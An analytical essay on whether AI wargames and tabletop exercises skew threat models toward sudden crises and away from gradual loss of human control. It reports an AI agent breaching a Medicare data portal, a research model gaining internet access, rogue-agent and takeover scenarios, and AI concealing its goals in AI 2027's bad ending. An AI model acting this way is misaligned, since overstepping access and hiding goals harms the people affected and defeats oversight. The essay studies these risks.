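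Experiments with simulated nuclear crises suggest that models can at least remember events from several turns earlier. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which 86% of matches included an accident, meaning an escalation greater than the players intended. Models took account of their own accidents in later turns, and one planned to exploit the impression that it had become unpredictable. But the models mostly kept escalating, and were worse at recognising when to stop than at taking account of earlier moves.

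Firms played by such models might also keep delegating because they had started. The simulation would then show an unstoppable slow loss of control for a reason unrelated to how real firms behave. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) gives another reason for caution, citing a study in which language models differed from human experts on how much aggression was appropriate. The same paper cites earlier research which found that other help from computers could also change play, making war games more rational and leading to more use of nuclear weapons.

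If simulated citizens choose only among familiar responses, a long simulation will make decline look more certain than it is. When people in the past disliked what a technology was doing to them, they sometimes created something new in response, such as a type of union or political party that hadn't existed before. A model may also have read the literature on gradual disempowerment and recognise the scenario. Schelling wanted to test whether someone who hadn't designed a scenario could see the pattern hidden in it, and a model that has already read descriptions of the pattern is a poor choice for that test.

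The rulings are the hardest part to fix. Unlike dice, a model can give a reason for every decision, but that reason may not be what produced it. Brennan and colleagues point out that a model judging an open-ended game has to invent results that nobody planned, which they regard as a useful kind of hallucination. It probably is useful when the next event in a crisis has to be interesting, but over 40 turns each invention becomes a fact that later ones build on.

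Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), an article by a practitioner, recommends that AI draft rulings and a person make the final decision. This works well for a game with a few dozen actions. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 40,000 actions would take a facilitator 333 hours, far longer than all 43 games of Intelligence Rising took. She could check a random 1% in a little over three hours and still learn whether the model had a consistent bias, such as always ruling in favor of companies, but she would probably miss a single bad ruling in year two that shaped everything afterwards.

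A smaller use of the technology avoids much of this. People could still play the ministers and company heads, while a few hundred simulated citizens reacted between turns and the facilitator read out the totals and some of their comments. The simulated citizens would still be alike in ways that real ones aren't, but the human players could question them and supply any imagination the models lacked.

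### The players' own assistants

The April game is more directly related to slow loss of control than its subject suggests, because the players actually relied on AI. All six used their assistants often and were generally open to their recommendations. Of those who answered a survey afterwards, three quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and all agreed that the assistant seemed accurate.

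The countries in the scenario had fictional names, and Snow Globe had been given very little information about them. As its designers intended, it generated plausible details and mixed them with facts about the real world. The players were therefore vouching for a source whose information was partly invented. Only one of the six, the player with by far the most practice using such tools, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

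The sample is tiny. Probably only four of the six players returned the survey, because six responses can't produce a three-quarters share or, with whole-number scores, an average rating of 4.25 out of 5. People may also be less suspicious in a game, where a wrong answer harms nobody. Brennan and colleagues set out to study how intelligence officers and AI could work well together, not to measure dependence.

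Chat logs from games with AI assistants could be used to measure delegation, since they record what each player asked and what the assistant proposed. In a longer game, a facilitator could count how many of a team's actions in each turn began as a suggestion from its assistant, and keep the number hidden until the end. This would track delegation without an invented rate or a theory of culture. Before revealing the number, the facilitator could ask the players to guess it.

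## Whether the imbalance distorts threat models

Most people influenced by AI games never play one. They come across the results later, in a published scenario, a list of recommendations or a colleague's change of mind. These results can shape their threat model, meaning their account of what could go wrong, how, and how likely it is. Players may notice that the rules favour crises, but someone who reads the results a year later probably won't know the rules.

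### From exercises to *AI 2027* and back

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario *AI 2027*. The group has now run its exercise more than 30 times, with players including researchers from AI companies, journalists and congressional staff.

The exercise starts partway through the scenario, in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI system that can program better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose this date because it is the last point they can predict with anything close to robustness. They also don't expect governments to intervene much before then, but do expect them to consider extreme measures afterwards. These reasons are sensible, but starting this late means that players arrive after any quiet delegation has already happened.

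Most runs end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments do too little and the leading company ends up with the power. All runs include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

Games helped shape the *AI 2027* scenario, which now supplies the games' starting point and, as Adler explains, the speed at which their AI improves. Someone who reads the scenario and then plays the exercise may therefore feel that two sources agree, although they are largely the same source.

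Much of the scenario came from elsewhere, though. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, cites separate forecasts of computing power, timelines and security. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, and when the team compounded such gains, the result was superintelligence in about a year. Games seem a more likely source for what presidents and companies do during that year, but the credits don't specify which parts came from games and which from other sources.

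Working on the scenario led Alexander to think that hacking would be one of the first AI skills to matter in world politics, and that safety would depend on a few insiders at the AI companies because events would move too fast for public campaigns or legislation. He doesn't attribute either view to the games, and the conclusion about insiders follows reasonably well from the one-year pace. But an exercise for eight to 14 people would give the same impression at any pace because so few people take part, so a player could come away with Alexander's conclusion without having his reasons for it.

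Writing can have similar effects. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast interview, Kokotajlo describes sessions in which people spent a couple of hours writing down how they expected the next few decades of AI to go. Several described the near future in detail, then wrote three dots and had superintelligence arrive 15 years later. On reflection, they decided that the gap was too long. They may have found a real inconsistency, but writers may also shorten a gap because they can't think of events to fill it, and 15 years of slow office reorganisation is hard to write about. We can find out by seeing whose forecasts do better. *AI 2027* has done well on at least one point, since it predicted the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes.

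Kokotajlo calls *AI 2027* only one of many possible futures, though the team considers it the most likely, and says they wrote just two endings because they had limited resources. The group also offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. *AI 2027* does partly cover slow loss of control. In the bad ending, the AI systems' real goals become clear only after people have put them in charge of everything, though this delegation takes only about a year.

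*AI 2027* has also influenced people who took no part in the games. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite it as an influential policy analysis that puts clarity ahead of exact comparison, and they follow its example when they compare AI with nuclear weapons. They also list gradual disempowerment among the risks that arms control should address, so *AI 2027* evidently didn't lead them to drop slow dangers from their threat model. Arms control may suit those dangers poorly, however. They note that inspectors verify nuclear treaties with physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, and that AI has no equivalent.

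Scenarios can also influence which policies seem worthwhile. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. This is a good way to expose vague ideas, but a training programme that takes ten years to work will fail the test in any scenario that ends after two years, however useful it would be if AI developed more slowly.

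### What the facilitators came to believe

Running Intelligence Rising changed the minds of its facilitators as well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They also became more willing to accept China winning the race, as long as an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy, because they thought this outcome far better than a global catastrophe.

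The facilitators' worry about war comes partly from watching trailing teams attack near the end of games, when they had no later turns in which to suffer the consequences. Their view of China depends on how players portrayed it, and players usually made it at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. But most players came from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The facilitators therefore saw what mostly Western players thought a Chinese government would do. The players may have been right, but running 43 games didn't make their guesses better informed.

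The paper also recommends that governments prepare for the possibility of nationalising AI companies. Nationalisation often helped in the games, but each game has two governments and two companies, so nationalising one company removes a quarter of the parties who have to agree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups build some of the most innovative AI but appear in the game only as occasional shocks. A real government that took over one large company would still have many others to deal with.

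After seeing so many outcomes depend on a dice roll, the facilitators came to respect the role of chance. They had chosen to use dice, so the rolls are no evidence that luck will decide what happens with AI. Their other examples are better evidence. Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers, each made a decision during the Cold War that probably prevented a nuclear war.

The facilitators' impression was that players often left more willing to believe that AI could transform the world. The designers made AI progress quickly in the game partly to have this effect, so it shows that the game can persuade players, but not that the belief is justified. A separate study was to check the facilitators' impressions with surveys and interviews.

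One of their main messages to policymakers is not about sudden events. They warn that governments and the public will keep reacting to the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of progress or invest in anticipating its effects. The games' rules encouraged this lag, but the advice is still sensible for anyone worried about bureaucratic inertia.

### From discussion notes to spending

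RAND has a more formal procedure, which turns notes from exercises such as Robot Insurgency into lists of capabilities and plans. Smith and colleagues write that such lists imply areas for investment, now or later.

The complete finding is that if rogue AI agents attack American infrastructure, officials will want to attribute the attack quickly and shut down particular machines. RAND explains that the scenario is hypothetical and that its team chose to emphasise loss of control. But a reader who skips to the list may remember only that officials need better attribution, and may mistake the designers' assumption about the danger for something the officials discovered.

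RAND's choice of players also affects the list. The team looked first for officials whose offices had worked on AI policy, then for agencies with important national security responsibilities. It invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. This group suits an exercise about a cyberattack. If someone from the Department of Labor had been there, the notes might have included questions about who still knew how to run the water supply, although an emergency would have left little time to discuss them.

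The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that Shamir and colleagues describe are a clearer example of selection. The organisers drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers effects on jobs and human autonomy as well as malfunctions and misuse, but they built the crisis around criminals using AI for cyberattacks. One exercise can't cover every risk, and cyberattacks are a reasonable choice. But senior officials who learned about the report mainly through the exercise would have spent their time on the sudden dangers it covers.

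### How much ten crises should change a belief

Games often end in a crisis because the format favours one, so such an ending may be only weak evidence about the real danger. Suppose a minister thinks the main danger from AI is equally likely to be sudden or slow. Suppose also that games about AI end in a sudden crisis 90% of the time if the danger is sudden, and 80% of the time if it is slow. After seeing one game end that way, the minister should raise the probability that the danger is sudden from 50% to only about 53%. These figures are invented, and the real gap may be smaller than ten percentage points, because the real world can affect a game's ending only through what its designers and players know about the world.

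The minister watches one game, which ends in a sudden crisis. Her belief that the danger is sudden should rise only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, because the game was likely to end this way whether or not the danger is sudden.

If she watches ten games that all end this way, she might multiply the odds by 9/8 for each one. That makes the odds about 3.2 to 1, so her belief rises to 76%. But this treats the games as independent. If they share a set of rules, those rules may have produced all ten endings.

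Suppose there is an even chance that the rules force a sudden ending whatever the players do. If the rules don't force one, games end suddenly 80% of the time when the danger is sudden and 60% of the time when it is slow. The chance of a sudden ending in a single game is still 90% when the danger is sudden and 80% when it is slow, but the results over several games are very different from before.

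| What the minister sees | Belief in a sudden danger if the games are independent | Belief if the rules may force the ending |
|---|---|---|
| One sudden ending | 53% | 53% |
| Ten sudden endings | 76% | 52% |
| Nine sudden endings and one other | 59% | 87% |

If the rules may force the ending, she learns slightly less about AI from ten crises in a row than from one. Without such rules, the chance of ten in a row would be only about 11% even if the danger were sudden, so she should become about 95% sure that the rules are responsible.

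The last row is more surprising. A single game that ends differently proves that the rules allow other endings, which makes the nine crises informative. The effect is so large because the example assumes that rules either force a crisis every time or have no influence at all. Real rules probably make a crisis more likely without forcing one, so a single exception would prove less. It would still make the other games more informative, so organisers who report only the usual ending leave out some of their best evidence.

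In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the cyberattacks that happen every time are less informative than the invasions of Taiwan that happen only sometimes. The game opens just after China has stolen an AI system, so further cyberattacks are unsurprising. The invasions show that players under the same rules can make different choices, but they don't show how likely a real invasion is.

### Reasons to accept the imbalance, and reasons not to

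One view is that crisis games hide slow dangers from the people best placed to deal with them. Officials already spend much of their time on emergencies, and an exercise usually gives them another one when it could give them a rare chance to think about something else. Even officials who still think a slow loss of control is possible can be affected, if they leave with a plan and a list of contacts for a cyberattack but not for a loss of skills over a decade.

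Saying that the imbalance hides slow dangers may overstate the problem, since officials can read the public literature on gradual disempowerment and RAND has run games about economic disruption. The problem is more serious where an exercise replaces other ways of learning, as it might for a minister who can spend only one afternoon on AI this year.

RAND can reply that it runs crisis exercises for preparation, not to show which dangers are most likely. A fire drill doesn't mislead anyone about how often fires happen. Alexander gives a political version of this argument in *Introducing Plan A*, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. If Friedman was right, a crisis game could even help with slow dangers, because a government might act on them only during a crisis. For example,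 players could come with a law about manual backups already drafted.

But the capabilities on RAND's lists cost much more than a fire drill. A government that can afford only one of a new attribution service and ten years of staff training has to judge which of the dangers they address is more likely or more harmful. If every exercise its officials attend is about attacks, they may judge how common attacks are by the number of exercises, though RAND never suggested doing so.

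Others defend the imbalance, arguing that sudden dangers leave less time to act. Alexander fears that the world could go from basically normal to completely controlled by a superintelligence within a year or two, too quickly for even a competent government to respond. On that view, people may face dangers that unfold over decades only if they first survive the sudden ones.

This is a strong argument if AI progress is that fast, but urgency also depends on how long a remedy takes. Suppose an attack could come in three years and preparing for it takes one. Suppose also that a ministry's last staff who can work without AI will retire in ten years, and rebuilding their skills will take twelve. The attack would come first, but the ministry is already two years late in starting to rebuild those skills.

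The AI Futures Project's own plan raises another difficulty. Its *AI 2040* announcement presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each tracks the other's chips, and the group estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be found. By Alexander's account, AI systems as capable as the best human minds can soon do most white-collar jobs. Every citizen receives a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. AI forecasters advise voters and politicians. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems share human aims, they give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make everyday policy.

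People in this future would be rich, but they would depend on AI for their income, advice and defence. This seems to match the conditions for gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The plan's ten years of research are meant to make the dependence safe, and they might. But averting the sudden danger also creates the years in which a slow one could develop, so the argument for dealing with sudden dangers first doesn't justify leaving slow ones for later.

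The plan also suggests that a longer format changes which dangers people notice. Alexander explains that the agreement can't last forever because arms treaties tend to break down, citing New START, which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. A country could use hidden chips to build a dangerous AI system in somewhat more than a decade, and better technology would gradually reduce the number of chips needed. The same group would have little reason to consider such slow processes in a game that starts nine months before superintelligence. This evidence is only suggestive, because the purpose changed as well as the length.

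Another argument is that slow processes end in crises, so games capture the stage that matters most. This fits Kasirzadeh's account, Christiano's "bang" and the bad ending of *AI 2027*, where years or months of dependence end in a collapse or a takeover. If a game has to fit into four hours, the last stage may well be the best one to play, because it reveals problems that went unseen during the period of dependence.

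However, people have the fewest remedies left in the last stage. The argument also doesn't apply to Christiano's "whimper" or any other account in which people lose control without a final crisis.

### The incidents of 2026

Real events can show which kinds of problem people have noticed and acted on, though they can't settle how AI will turn out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, and soon began planning tougher measures on AI.

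In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

The players in RAND's exercises had also wanted to stop particular systems without stopping everything. A company can halt its own training much more easily than a government can shut down others' machines, and there is no sign that the exercises inspired the pauses. But the exercises give some support to the case for preparation, since the players asked for something that a company needed in a real incident.

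OpenAI's pauses fit less well with Intelligence Rising, in which no team about to deploy the most advanced AI ever chose to wait. Some players did pause at an earlier stage, often with good results, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic". The OpenAI cases show that a leading company will sometimes stop, at least for a week or two, but not what it would do if a rival were about to win.

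### Missing jobs and agreeable chatbots

Slow changes have left different evidence. In November 2026, Axios reported that white-collar jobs were missing in the United States because employers had never filled them.

AI is only a possible cause, since companies also hire fewer people when business is slow. If AI did cause many of the missing jobs, this would be a good example of economic delegation without an event. A company that leaves 500 vacancies unfilled over three years probably won't make the news the way it would if it fired 500 people, and the people it would have hired may never know that they missed out on a job.

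Chatbots provide more direct evidence about AI, though less about jobs or institutions. *Who's in Charge?* used an AI model to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried this risk.

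The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some cases, users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study mainly measured the potential for harm, and its definition excludes most loss of skill, so it can't show that people are losing control of their institutions. But it does show how a slow problem could escape attention. People rarely complain about something they like, and users rated the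 conversations with at least a moderate risk more favorably than average.

### Which of these prompted policy?

Both incidents led to action within months. Australia began planning new measures, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. Laws or company rules that followed from the missing jobs or the chatbot study are harder to name. The report on missing jobs is too recent for its lack of consequences to mean much, but the chatbot study has been out since January 2026.

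This is roughly what Smith and colleagues expected when they wrote that AI policy would develop through crises and specific incidents. Crisis games are therefore a fairly realistic guide to what governments respond to, but a much weaker guide to which dangers are worst, because incidents are easier to see than trends. Suppose there were equal numbers of harmful incidents and equally harmful trends, and people noticed 90% of the incidents but only 20% of the trends. Incidents would then make up 82% of known problems. A government that based its threat model on known problems would give too much weight to incidents, as would one that based it on how games end.

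Incidents aren't always visible either. The Australian government didn't know about the Medicare breach for about three months, so it could respond only after the breach was disclosed. Slow changes might prompt more policy if someone had a duty to report them. For example, a company might have to report how many of its decisions no longer involve a person.

Neither of the slow changes has ended in a crisis so far, which is weak evidence against the idea that games capture the last stage of such changes. However, the chatbot data cover only about a year, and a slow process could take much longer to reach a crisis. The Medicare breach fits the idea better. It was a late result of delegation, in the sense that the agent could break in only after people had given it work to do and the freedom to act. But the obvious remedies, such as tighter access and faster reporting, would address the breach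 and not the delegation. To address the delegation too, the Australian government would have to ask which of its services already depend on such agents, and whether anyone could still run them without one.
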